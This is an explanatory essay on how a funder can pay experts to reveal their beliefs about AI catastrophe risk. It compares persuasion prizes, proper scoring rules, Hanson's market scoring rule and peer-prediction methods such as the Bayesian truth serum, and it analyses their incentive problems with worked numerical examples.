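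Suppose an expert's private judgment could be any probability from 0 to 100%, all equally likely, and the expert wants the judge to end up ten percentage points above it. If the judge took precise numbers at face value, every expert would add ten points, and the judge would learn to subtract them. The most informative stable arrangement has only two messages. Experts below 30% say "low" and the judge adopts 15%, while experts above 30% say "high" and the judge adopts 65%. An expert at exactly 30% wants the judge at 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, so either message serves equally well. If the bias were two points, the expert could convey five categories, and if it were 25 points or more, the judge would learn nothing.

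An expert who earns more as the judge's credence rises is in an even worse position, because they would say "high" whatever the evidence. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) describe the two extremes. If speaker and listener want the same thing, the speaker can convey everything, and if their interests are directly opposed, talk helps neither of them.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as the ends of a continuum. Most essays on AI risk fall between the two. A reader can look up an experiment that the author cites, but cannot check the author's statement that a decade in the field has left them worried, or that they looked for contrary evidence and found none.

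### What an investigator can do to a rational judge

A persuader who does not yet know the facts can choose what to investigate. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how much this choice helps the persuader when the judge is perfectly rational and the persuader must report the result in full.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. If the investigation always found the truth, the judge would convict only those 30%. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. It implicates 60% of all defendants, and half of these are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and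 still convicts twice as many people as are guilty.

But the prosecutor cannot raise the judge's average credence in guilt. In this example, the judge's credence is 50% for six defendants in ten and zero for the other four, which still averages 30%. A rational judge's expected later credence always equals the present one. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only limit the judge's rationality places on the prosecutor, so any set of later credences with the right average is possible if a suitable investigation exists.

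The same limit applies to a funder that starts at 15%. An entrant who only wants to raise the funder's credence to 35% can succeed at most three times in seven, because the credence must average 15% and cannot fall below zero when the entrant fails. An entrant who wants to lower it to 7% can succeed up to 91% of the time, because a few failures that raise it to 100% are enough to bring the average back to 15%.

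An entrant who will accept either prize can win every time. Suppose an investigation leaves the funder at 7% with probability 5/7 and at 35% with probability 2/7:

5/7 × 7% + 2/7 × 35% = 5% + 10% = 15%

The entrant collects $500,000 whichever result comes up, but the funder still learns something. The investigation gives the high result two times in three if AI is going to cause the catastrophe, and about 22% of the time if not. The funder's expected Brier score falls from 0.1275 to 0.1115, an improvement of about one eighth. Both results pay the same, so the entrant has no reason to lie about which one came up. However, an entrant whose work nobody could check might skip the investigation and make up a result.

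The larger prizes give entrants a reason to do better research. Suppose an investigation had a five-in-six chance of moving the credence to just under 3% and a one-in-six chance of moving it to just over 75%. Either result would win $1.5 million, and the investigation would cut the expected Brier score by more than half. The entrant would earn nothing extra by learning more after that.

Entrants may not be able to find an investigation this informative, and unlike the prosecutor, they have no legal duty to report the result. An entrant can try several analyses and publish only the one that crosses a threshold. Gentzkow and Kamenica found that letting people hide results need not change the outcome if they can prove which investigations they ran and what they found. The judge then treats a missing result as a bad one, but judges can do this only if they know that the analysis exists.

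### Thresholds, bits and squares

Nuño Sempere urged Beckstead and colleagues to pay for each bit of information instead of using thresholds, but he did not specify how to count bits. The simplest way is to count how many times an essay doubles or halves the judge's odds.

Suppose two independent essays each contain evidence that should double the funder's odds. The first moves the funder from 15% to 26% and wins nothing. The second moves the funder from 26% to 41%, crossing the 35% threshold, and wins $500,000, though its evidence is no stronger. If the funder paid per bit, both essays would earn the same amount.

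Order matters even more when the evidence conflicts. An essay that quadruples the odds moves the funder's probability from 15% to 41%, and its author wins. If an essay that halves the odds arrives first, the probability falls to 8%, then rises to 26%, and neither author wins. Sempere added that most people would much rather have a guaranteed payment than a one-in-ten chance of a prize ten times as large, so a threshold discourages authors who could contribute something modest.

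Payment per bit also rewards authors for submitting evidence on both sides, provided that the judge records a credence after each piece. An author with one argument that doubles the odds and another that halves them is paid for two bits if they submit the arguments separately, but gets nothing if they combine them in a balanced essay. Authors would therefore have a reason to split their work into pieces.

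Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that small updates are worth much less to a funder than Sempere's rule would pay for them. Suppose a funder thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive soon or late, and splits its money evenly between projects suited to each case. If it updates to 51% on one case, it moves 1% of its money, and that money does about 1% more good. If it updates to 60%, it moves 10% of its money, and that money does about 10% more good, so the total gain is about a hundred times as large. The value of an update therefore grows roughly with the square of its size.

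Here is what each rule would pay if every rule paid $500,000 for raising the credence from 15% to 35%. The figures for the fixed prize leave out the smaller awards the Future Fund could make at its discretion.

| New credence | Fixed prize at 35% | Payment per bit | Payment by the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | Nothing | $67,000 | $5,000 |
| 25% | Nothing | $285,000 | $125,000 |
| 34% | Nothing | $480,000 | $451,000 |
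| 35% | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $777,000 | $1,531,000 |

Cotton-Barratt also suggested basing the total prize on how much the funder's views changed overall, then dividing it among the essays responsible. That would remove the advantage of splitting or combining essays, though the funder would have to decide who deserved the credit.

Sempere agreed that large shifts might be much more valuable, but distinguished what a funder values from what it should reward. Sempere thought that rewarding people for providing information is less vulnerable to quirks of the rules than rewarding them for changing minds. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that Cotton-Barratt's example assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of spending on a project adds the same benefit. But Finnveden thought the square rule held more widely. Finnveden added that to an outsider who already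 believed 60%, the funder's first step from 50% to 51% might be worth ten times what the funder thought, and the last step to 60% might be worth very little.

The two proposals are more similar than they look, because bits can be counted another way. Information theorists take the change in the logarithm of each answer's probability and average these changes using the new credences. On this count, moving from 50% to 60% is worth about a hundred times as much as moving from 50% to 51%. With logarithmic returns, the result is exactly proportional to the funder's gain from moving its money. Paying this way may also suit the researchers. In *Costly Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) assume that an investigation's cost is proportional to the uncertainty it is expected to remove. If that is right, the payment would rise with the cost.

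If the judge is rational, paying by the square also gives the persuader a reason to be fully open. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a persuader does best by revealing everything when the payoff curves upwards as the judge's belief changes, as the square does. The average squared change in a rational judge's credence also equals the expected improvement in the judge's Brier score. For the investigation that leads to 7% or 35%, both are 0.016. A funder with such a judge could pay for persuasion today and, on average, reward the same work as if it had waited decades to pay for accuracy.

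### Judges who make mistakes

A real judge may be moved by an essay that contains no evidence. To raise the judge's credence in a catastrophe from 15% to above 35%, the essay only has to seem like evidence just over three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. To lower it to 7%, the essay has to seem about 2.3 times as likely if the catastrophe is not coming. Good prose or a mistake the judge overlooks might be enough.

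In a large contest, such errors are likely to produce a winner. Suppose a hundred people submit worthless essays and the judge considers each one separately, starting from 15%. Suppose also that the judge's errors are unbiased and follow a bell curve in log-odds, with about two thirds of the essays seeming to be evidence of no more than 1.6 to 1 in either direction. Any one essay then has only about a 6% chance of crossing a threshold, but the chance that at least one of the hundred does is over 99%. Milgrom describes a similar effect in auctions, where the winner tends to be a bidder who has overestimated what the object is worth. A careful bidder therefore bids less, and a careful judge would similarly discount the essay that seemed most convincing.

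Changing the payment rule does not solve the problem. Paying by the square would give the largest rewards to the essays that misled the judge most. Under Grace's rule, an informant who could sway the judge with empty arguments could always earn another fee. The judge's final answer would then depend on when the period ended.

Rival advocates do better because one gains by exposing the other's mistakes, but the judge still has to recognise a good rebuttal. Competition and repeated fees can bring out evidence that a judge would not have known to ask for, but they cannot make the judge weigh it correctly. Unless the judge does so, a funder that pays for changed minds has no assurance that the new beliefs are truer than the old ones.

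## Paying for accuracy with proper scoring rules and markets

A funder who pays for accuracy commits to a formula instead of relying on a judge. Forecasters state their probabilities, and the outcome determines what each of them earns. A persuasive essay earns its author nothing unless the accompanying forecast is accurate, so nobody gains by fooling readers.

Forecasters also build up a record. If one forecaster correctly gives an event a 70% chance and another gives it 60%, the first will score higher on that single question only 70% of the time. Over 400 independent questions of that kind, the first will have the higher total score about 98% of the time.

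The best evidence for this approach comes from tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran on geopolitical questions. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, reports that the programme that identified the superforecasters had an average error (Brier score) 25% to 70% lower than that of the comparison groups, on more than 400 questions over four years. One of these groups was a prediction market of intelligence analysts who could see classified information.

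### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is (r − x)², where r is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster whose credence is p expects a score of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), and (r − p)² is smallest when the report r equals the credence p. An honest report therefore gives the best expected score whatever the credence, so the Brier score is proper. Misreporting worsens the expected score by (r − p)², which is 0.01 for a report ten percentage points off the credence and only 0.0001 for a report one point off.

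The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right, and negative for everyone else. The expected score, p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), is also highest when r equals p, so this rule is proper too. A false report has an expected cost of

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when a forecaster calls something very unlikely and it happens. Under the Brier score, forecasts of 0.1% and 0.0001% then both receive a penalty of almost 1, the maximum. Under the logarithmic score, the penalties are 6.9 and 13.8, and the penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters, because it gives experts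 a reason to think carefully before giving an extremely low one. Karger and colleagues prefer it for existential risks for similar reasons.

### Hanson's market scoring rule

A funder that scores twenty experts separately ends up with twenty forecasts and no agreed way to combine them. A betting market produces a single price, but traders need someone to bet against, and a careful trader should wonder what the other side knows. The economist Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed a market scoring rule that avoids both problems. The market always displays one current forecast, which anyone can change, and each trader receives

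score of the new forecast − score of the previous forecast

Here is how this works if the market starts at 50% and the score is $100 × [1 − (r − x)²].

| Trade | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ana raises the forecast to 70% | $16 | −$24 |
| Ben lowers it to 60% | −$7 | $13 |
| Carla raises it to 90% | $15 | −$45 |
| Total | $24 | −$56 |

If the event happens, Ana and Carla profit because they moved the forecast towards the truth, and Ben loses money because he moved it away. Traders put down a deposit to cover their possible losses. Anyone who disagrees with the current forecast expects to profit by correcting it. If Carla's credence is 90% when the forecast is 60%, her expected gain is $100 × (0.9 − 0.6)², or $9.

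The funder's total bill depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people trade in between, and in this example it can never exceed $25. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that the logarithmic version has a further advantage for conditional questions. A trader can bet on how likely an AI catastrophe is if a licensing law passes, and the bet won't change the market's forecast of whether the law will pass.

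Ordinary betting markets have a good record on questions that resolve soon. Hanson reports that the Iowa Electronic Market was closer to the result than major opinion polls in about three quarters of comparisons on US presidential elections. Markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. There is less evidence about what payment adds to Hanson's own design. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2016) describes DAGGRE, an IARPA-funded project on foreign events with about 300 users a month. DAGGRE paid its users, but not according to their performance.

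### A forecast of extinction by 2100

Consider an expert in 2022 who believed there was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but reported 0.38%, about an eighth as much. A funder deciding how much to spend on AI risk would care a great deal about that difference. Under the Brier score, the expected cost to the expert is

(0.03 − 0.0038)² ≈ 0.00069

If the funder pays $1,000 × (1 − Brier score), the false report costs the expert 69 cents on average. The money would arrive 78 years later, in 2100. At 5% interest, a dollar paid then is worth about 2.2 cents in 2022, so the expert would give up only 1.5 cents.

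An honest expert has little reason to do research either. Suppose a month's work would move the expert's credence from 3% to either 1% or 5%, with equal probability. That would raise the expected payment in 2100 by 40 cents, which is worth less than a cent in 2022.

The false report costs much more under the logarithmic score. If we scale that score so that a forecast of 50% loses $250 under both rules, reporting 0.38% instead of 3% has an expected cost of about $13, 19 times as much as under the Brier score. Discounted over 78 years, that is still only 29 cents.

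The funder can increase the payments, since a proper score multiplied by a positive constant is still proper. To make the false report cost $10 in 2022 money under the Brier score, the funder would have to offer a maximum payment of about $650,000 in 2100. If it could invest at 5%, it would need to set aside about $14,600 for each forecaster on this one question. That is affordable for a small panel, though most of its members would have to care about money that their heirs would collect.

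Small incentives may still improve forecasts. Lehmann describes an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues on low-probability events, in which Brier scoring made forecasts more accurate than simply asking for them. But the IARPA tournaments provide little evidence about such events, because their organisers chose questions they thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of resolving "yes". Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge sound statistical reasons to expect the gains from their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer.

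Some scholars would punish underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because underestimates are more dangerous. But such a rule is not proper. If the Brier penalty were doubled whenever the catastrophe happened, an expert who believed 3% would do best to report 5.8%. Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters should give their honest probabilities and leave policymakers to decide how cautious to be. Otherwise, readers would not know whether a high number reflected evidence or advocacy.

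### Nobody to pay after extinction

So far, the calculations have assumed that the expert can collect the money whatever happens. If humanity is extinct, nobody can pay the expert, and the expert could not spend the money anyway. Only the payment for survival matters, so the expected payment becomes

(1 − p) × $1,000 × (1 − r²)

The expected payment is highest when the reported probability r is zero, whatever the expert believes. An expert who thinks extinction is 3% likely expects $970.00 from reporting zero and $969.13 from reporting honestly. An expert who thinks it is 90% likely also does best by reporting zero. Switching to the logarithmic score doesn't help, because its infinite penalty for a forecast of zero applies only if extinction happens, and then nobody is left to pay it.

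Lehmann gives the more ordinary example of a firm that asks an employee how likely it is to go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm will pay only after the quarter ends, the employee should say zero, because a bankrupt firm couldn't pay. Hanson states the underlying assumption that money is worth the same to the forecaster whether or not the event happens. Economists have ways to correct for moderate differences in that value, but no payment can compensate a forecaster after human extinction.

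A catastrophe that leaves survivors causes a smaller distortion. Suppose an expert's credence is 15%, the Future Fund's starting figure for losing control of AGI, and the expert expects money to be worth half as much to them after the catastrophe. Their best report under the Brier score is then about 8%.

Markets have the same problem. If a market scoring rule displays a 3% chance of extinction, anyone can lower the forecast to zero, collecting a small profit if humanity survives and losing nothing of value if it doesn't. A forecast of zero would therefore be uninformative, since traders would push it there whether they thought extinction was impossible or likely.

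### Proposed repairs

In one proposed bet, a sceptic pays a worried expert $100 now, and the expert repays a larger sum in 2100 if humanity is still here. At 5% interest, $100 grows to about $4,495 over 78 years, so a sceptic who is certain of survival would want at least that much. An expert who believes there is a 3% chance of never having to repay should be willing to promise up to $4,634. Both can benefit from the bet because the expert can spend the money before any catastrophe.

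However, an expert who believed 0.38% should be willing to promise up to $4,513. The difference between the two beliefs changes the maximum repayment by only $122 in 2100, or about $2.70 in 2022 money. In terms of interest, an expert who believes 3% should accept a rate of 5.04% instead of 5%. Someone who simply needed a loan might accept a much higher rate. The sceptic also has to worry that the expert will die or go bankrupt before repaying. The expert could put up collateral, but then could not freely spend an equal amount of money in the meantime, and the purpose of paying early was to let the expert spend the money.

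Another proposal is to bet on interest rates or asset prices. As the prize-winning interest-rate essay argued, rates should rise if people come to expect extinction, so an expert who thinks investors underestimate the risk can bet on higher rates. The expert will profit as soon as investors become more worried, without having to wait until 2100.

This bet pays the expert for predicting what other investors will come to believe, whether or not they are right. If investors remain calm until the catastrophe, the expert loses the bet despite being right. The signal is also weak. A 3% chance of extinction spread evenly over 78 years would add only about 0.04 percentage points to annual interest rates, and ordinary inflation news can move them far more. Even a clear rise in rates would be ambiguous, because by the essay's argument, rates would also rise if people expected AI to make them rich.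 AI companies' share prices are no better a guide, since they depend mainly on expected profits.

A third approach is to score forecasters on precursors, earlier events that would make the catastrophe more or less likely. Karger and colleagues propose arranging these in conditional trees. Their illustration from 2022 starts with whether AI will score above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030. The chance that annual global economic growth exceeds 15% by 2045 is 45% if it does and 10% if it does not. The tree ends with the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070. For contrast, they give a tree that starts with whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series, where the chance of rapid growth is 15% either way.

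The "evidence ratio" measures how useful a question is. It is the gap between forecasters' average answers on the two branches, divided by how much forecasters disagree within each branch. A good question moves the later forecasts a lot and brings forecasters closer together.

The funder can pay for accuracy on the programming question by 2030, and perhaps on growth by 2045. But it can't pay for accuracy on the final step, from rapid growth to catastrophe, where people who agree about AI's abilities often disagree most. The evidence ratio doesn't solve this, because it measures what forecasters believe about the connection, and they could all agree and be wrong. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how quickly the predictive links weaken over time. Whether skill on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones is also disputed.

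A forecast can also help prevent or cause a precursor, such as an accident at an AI company. Proper scoring rules then generally stop rewarding honesty. In the model of *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), the only possible exception is a credence of exactly 50%.

### Contests that reward extreme forecasts

Even on questions that resolve promptly, organisers usually give prizes to the top-ranked forecasters rather than paying everyone by score, which is cheaper to administer and attracts more attention. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can reward dishonesty. Suppose you think an event has an 80% chance of happening, and you expect your only rival to report 90%. If you report 80%, you win only if the event does not happen, which you think has a 20% chance. If you report 95%, you win if it does happen,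 which you think has an 80% chance.

Some contestants do choose their predictions to improve their ranking. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on the data science site Kaggle, explained afterwards that he had modelled the other contestants' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. The tournament that produced the superforecasters also ranked people by score and gave that title to the top 2%.

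Witkowski and colleagues prove that if forecasts and outcomes alone determine a contest's winner, honest reporting cannot always be strictly the best strategy. They instead pick the winner by a lottery in which better scores give a better chance of winning. With two forecasters and one question, each has a 50% chance, plus or minus half the difference between their scores. In the example above, if both report honestly, your chance is 48.5% if the event happens and 58.5% if it does not, which averages 50.5% by your own forecast. Reporting 95% would lower that average to about 49.4%.

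When a forecasting contest is designed to reward honesty, luck largely decides who wins. Witkowski and colleagues show that running a separate lottery for each of many independent questions makes the best forecaster almost certain to win overall, but this doesn't help with a single question such as human extinction. Exaggeration does less harm if the organiser only wants a group average. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model by Lichtendahl and colleagues in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones, though they add that better methods of combining forecasts can make use of honest reports.

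### Risk aversion and misunderstood incentives

Forecasters who dislike risk shift their reports towards 50%, which can greatly exaggerate the danger when the question is about a rare event. Suppose a forecaster's credence is 3%, the payment is $100 × (1 − Brier score), and the forecaster has no other money and values each doubling of the payment equally. The best report is about 12%. Reporting 12% instead of 3% lowers the payment by $1.35 if the event does not happen, but raises it from $5.91 to $22.56 if it does.

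If the funder knows exactly how much each forecaster dislikes risk, it can adjust the payments so that honest reporting is again the forecaster's best strategy. If it does not, Liu and Saona show that fixed payments can reliably reveal little more than which outcome the forecaster thinks is more likely. The usual solution is to reward forecasters with chances of winning a fixed prize. A forecaster who wants the prize should then maximise the chance of winning it, however much they dislike risk.

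Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this solution on University of Pittsburgh students. They told the students the chance that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that chance. The reports determined each student's chance of winning $8. All the students learned that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning, but only some saw the exact odds attached to each report.

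The students who saw the odds gave false answers 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. When the true chance was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%, and the students who saw the odds tended to err towards 50%. In another group, false answers became more common as the students learned the odds from the results of earlier rounds.

The odds make this mistake tempting. If the true chance of red is 80%, a student who reports 70% lowers their chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. Their overall chance of winning falls only from 84% to 83%. One student noticed that a report of 50% would win the prize 75% of the time whichever urn came up, and mostly reported close to 50%. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false answers to 32.5%, which was still more than when students saw no odds.

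Danz and colleagues found a similar effect with the ordinary Brier payment. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the pull towards 50%. Experts on AI risk may understand the rules better than these students did, but they would also have less to lose by misreporting, because the students' urn question had a known answer and paid out the same day.

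A funder could tell forecasters that honesty pays best and leave out the details of the incentives, though Danz and colleagues are uneasy about incentives that work only when people don't understand them. They suggest asking simpler questions with larger rewards for a correct answer. For example, a funder that would change its grants only if the risk exceeded 10% could ask each expert whether they think the risk is above or below 10%.

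### Numbers without reasons

A forecast alone isn't enough for a funder to decide which projects to pay for, even if it is perfectly honest and accurate. Karger and colleagues write, "Forecasts without explanations—42%—leave human beings frustrated." Thoughtful sceptics are unlikely to change their minds because of a number, even one from a sound process.

Hanson's conditional markets could help the funder choose a policy without traders having to explain their estimates. Traders could estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without government licensing of advanced AI, and the difference would suggest whether licensing helps. But the difference could also reflect the circumstances in which governments adopt licensing. If they did so only after a serious accident, licensing might appear to increase the risk.

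Paying traders for accuracy gives them no reason to explain their bets, so the funder can't tell from the bets which of these readings is right. Karger and colleagues propose paying for explanations that improve other people's forecasts. That would give traders a reason to explain, but it also requires questions that resolve.

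## Peer prediction and truth serums

A funder that will not be around to observe an outcome can still pay experts based on how their answers compare with one another. Lehmann reviews more than 25 payment rules that do this. The rules are designed to make honesty each expert's best strategy, provided that the other experts are honest too.

### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule, called output agreement, rewards two people if their answers match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a 2004 computer game in which two strangers looked at the same image and scored if they typed the same label. The game collected labels cheaply, but only obvious ones. As Lehmann points out, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to score by typing "lynx", because the partner probably doesn't know the species.

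Experts on AI risk would face the same temptation to misreport their views. Suppose a funder asks them whether the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 is at least 5%, and pays $100 to anyone whose answer matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. An expert who believes the answer is yes but expects 70% of colleagues to say no earns $30 on average by answering honestly and $70 by lying. If experts respond to this incentive, the funder learns what they expect the majority to say instead of what they believe.

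### Scoring the prediction behind an answer

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, solved this problem by scoring the prediction that an answer implies. They intended the method for reviews of products, papers and proposals. In a version of their example, a grant proposal is equally likely to be strong or weak. Each reviewer has an 85% chance of liking a strong proposal and a 45% chance of liking a weak one. Everyone knows these figures, but only the reviewer knows whether they liked this proposal.

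1. The reviewer reports "like" or "dislike".
2. The funder uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely a second reviewer is to like the proposal, given that report. The answer is 71% after "like" and 54% after "dislike".
3. The funder applies a proper scoring rule to that probability, treating the second reviewer's report as the outcome.

A reviewer who dislikes the proposal still thinks that the second reviewer probably liked it, so output agreement would reward a false "like". Under the logarithmic score, an honest "dislike" has an expected score of

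0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69

while a false "like" has an expected score of

0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 ≈ −0.75

Honesty is the reviewer's best strategy because the funder then scores them on the probability they actually hold. The reviewer does not have to calculate anything, and the funder can add a constant so that no payment is negative.

The funder can also multiply the scores to outweigh a conflict of interest. If a reviewer would gain $100 from the proposal's success, the funder would have to pay about $1,500 per point to make an honest "dislike" worthwhile. A reviewer who reported "like" would then earn about $1,350 more if the second reviewer agreed than if they disagreed.

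The funder needs the 50%, 85% and 45% figures to calculate these scores. A website can estimate such figures from thousands of past ratings, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes and what experts thought before each one.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The MIT researcher Dražen Prelec proposed a way round this in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. An expert who gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be receives a score of

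ln(x / y) + α × [the sum, over all the possible answers, of xₖ ln(pₖ / xₖ)]

In the first term, x is the share of experts who gave the same answer as this expert, and y is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The term is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted. In the second term, xₖ is the share of experts who gave answer k, pₖ is the share this expert predicted, and α is a positive weight chosen by the funder. This term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

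Suppose 40% of experts answer "5% or more" to the extinction question, but on average the experts predicted that 30% would. The first term gives ln(0.40/0.30), or about 0.29, to each expert who answered "5% or more" and ln(0.60/0.70), or about −0.15, to each who answered "under 5%". In the second term, an expert who predicted 30% loses 0.02, while one who predicted 10% loses 0.31. If α is 1, all the experts' scores sum to zero.

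This scheme rewards honesty because each expert's own opinion is evidence about how common that opinion is. Suppose all the experts initially think the share who privately believe "5% or more" is equally likely to be 40% or 20%. Those who hold that opinion update towards the higher figure and predict 33%, while those who don't hold it predict 29%. If the true share is 40%, the average prediction is about 30%, as in the example. Experts who hold an opinion therefore expect it to be more common than the group predicts on average.

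| Expert's real opinion | Probability given to the 40% case | Expected first term for answering "5% or more" | Expected first term for answering "under 5%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 2/3 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Under 5% | 3/7 | −0.10 | 0.01 |

Both kinds of expert do best by giving their real opinion, even though "5% or more" is the minority answer in either case.

### Surprisingly popular answers

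The same two questions can also help a funder decide which answer to believe. In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed choosing the answer that is more common than people predicted. In the example, this "surprisingly popular" rule picks "5% or more", although 60% of the experts rejected it.

The reasoning is clearest for a question with a known answer, such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but also expect most others to say yes. The correct answer, "no", is therefore more common than predicted.

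The rule was correct more often than a majority vote in the original tests, but Lehmann notes that it did not significantly beat majority voting in a later study by Wilkening and colleagues. It also had little advantage over simpler methods in several other experiments. Prelec's laboratory has applied the truth serum to chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting, according to MIT's *bayesian truth serum*.

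On AI risk, an answer could be surprisingly popular only because the people who believe it keep quiet. If worried employees of AI companies hide their views, their colleagues will underestimate how many of them there are, and the rule will favour their answer whether or not the worry is justified. Sceptics who keep quiet at AI safety organisations would push the result the other way.

### Do AI experts fit the assumptions?

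The truth serum assumes that experts share a common prior, so they would all hold the same beliefs if they had the same evidence. Without a common prior, an expert can expect honesty to score worse than lying. Suppose an expert thinks the risk is 5% or more, but believes that only 20% of colleagues agree and that their average prediction of that share is 30%. The expected first term of the expert's score is then about −0.41 for answering honestly and about 0.13 for lying.

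Open Philanthropy's judges worked for the same funder, yet their credences differed widely, so a common prior is doubtful even within one organisation. Researchers could use answers to the truth serum's two questions to check for a common prior, but Lehmann found no study that reported doing so. Miller and colleagues suggest also asking people for their prior beliefs, preferably before they see the product they are rating. Experts on AI risk can't be asked that early, because they have already spent years looking at the evidence.

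Experts may also know things about one another that the funder doesn't. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a mixed panel who can guess how the computer scientists will react to a proposal and may adjust their own report to match. They suggest asking for a separate rating from the point of view of each discipline. Deliberati's *Information Elicitation Mechanisms* describes the same weakness in basic peer prediction, where people who know their opinion is unpopular can do better by lying.

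Prelec's original rule also needs a very large group, which would be hard to find among specialists in AI risk. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes showed in 2012 that three people are enough for a yes-or-no question. Their version takes a colleague's prediction, say 30%, and raises it if the expert answers "5% or more" or lowers it if the expert answers "under 5%". It then scores the adjusted prediction against a third expert's answer and scores the expert's own prediction separately.

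The need for independent evidence is harder to avoid. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) defines evidence as independent if, once the true answer is known, one person's evidence doesn't help predict anyone else's. Two diners who try the same restaurant on different nights might come close to meeting this condition. But experts on AI risk read the same reports, work for a small number of companies and nonprofits, and discuss the subject with the same friends. If twenty of them take their view from one influential essay, their agreement provides little more evidence than the essay itself.

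Asking people to predict others' answers can help detect this kind of overlap. Asa Palley and Jack Soll developed a way to combine forecasts that uses these predictions to avoid counting shared information more than once. According to Lehmann, it worked best in artificial tasks built to match its assumptions, and reduced error by only about 1% on real basketball games.

Asking only whether the risk exceeds 5% also lumps together an expert who believes 6% and one who believes 90%. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that with such coarse answers, people in equilibrium switch answers at a threshold that depends on how they expect their peers to answer. That threshold may not be 5%. Miller and colleagues could guarantee honest answers in broad categories when there were only two types of product, but only by choosing the category boundaries to suit the payments.

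Most of these guarantees also concern average scores, so *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for rules that suit people who dislike risk. Under such a rule, honesty gives an expert at least as good a chance as lying of earning more than any given sum.

### Agreeing to say nothing

Even if all the assumptions hold, experts can often do as well or better if they all ignore their evidence. Suppose the reviewers in the grant example all report "like" without reading anything. Each scores −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 if they all read the proposal and report honestly. At $1,500 per point, each earns about $440 more for less work. A reviewer whose colleagues are honest gains only about $36 by reading the proposal instead of guessing. Always saying "like" is an uninformative equilibrium, because no reviewer can gain by changing alone.

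A smaller group can sometimes gain as well. In an example from *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025), 40 of 100 people can raise their average payment if they agree on a plan before seeing their evidence. The plan fails if it must also suit every member after they see their evidence.

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a way to make blanket agreement worthless in 2013. Under their rule, people answer many similar questions, and two people's payment for a question they share is

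1 if they agree, or 0 if they don't, minus the rate of agreement expected by chance

The funder estimates how often two experts would agree by chance from their answers to other questions. Suppose each expert says "yes" to 60% of questions. They would agree by chance 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time. If they agree on 80% of the questions they share, they earn 0.80 − 0.52, or 0.28, per question on average. Two experts who always say "yes" agree every time, but their chance rate is also 100%, so they earn nothing. Two who flip coins also earn nothing on average.

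A later version, correlated agreement, handles questions with more than two answers. It rewards pairs of answers that occur together more often than they would by chance, so an expert who says "5%" might earn a reward when a colleague says "10%". Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated this and other rules on three million peer assessments by students on edX, an online course platform.

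Nobody can ask millions of similar questions about the future of humanity. The mathematics also treats the questions as independent draws from the same source, which is roughly true of essays from one class. A funder could ask about AI catastrophes by 2050, by 2070 and by 2100, but an expert's answers to all three would depend on largely the same beliefs. Two experts who sincerely answered "likely" every time would earn nothing, just like two who gave that answer without thinking. Some of the more elaborate rules need more than twice as many questions as there are possible answers, so Lehmann calculates that ten answer options would require about 20 questions.

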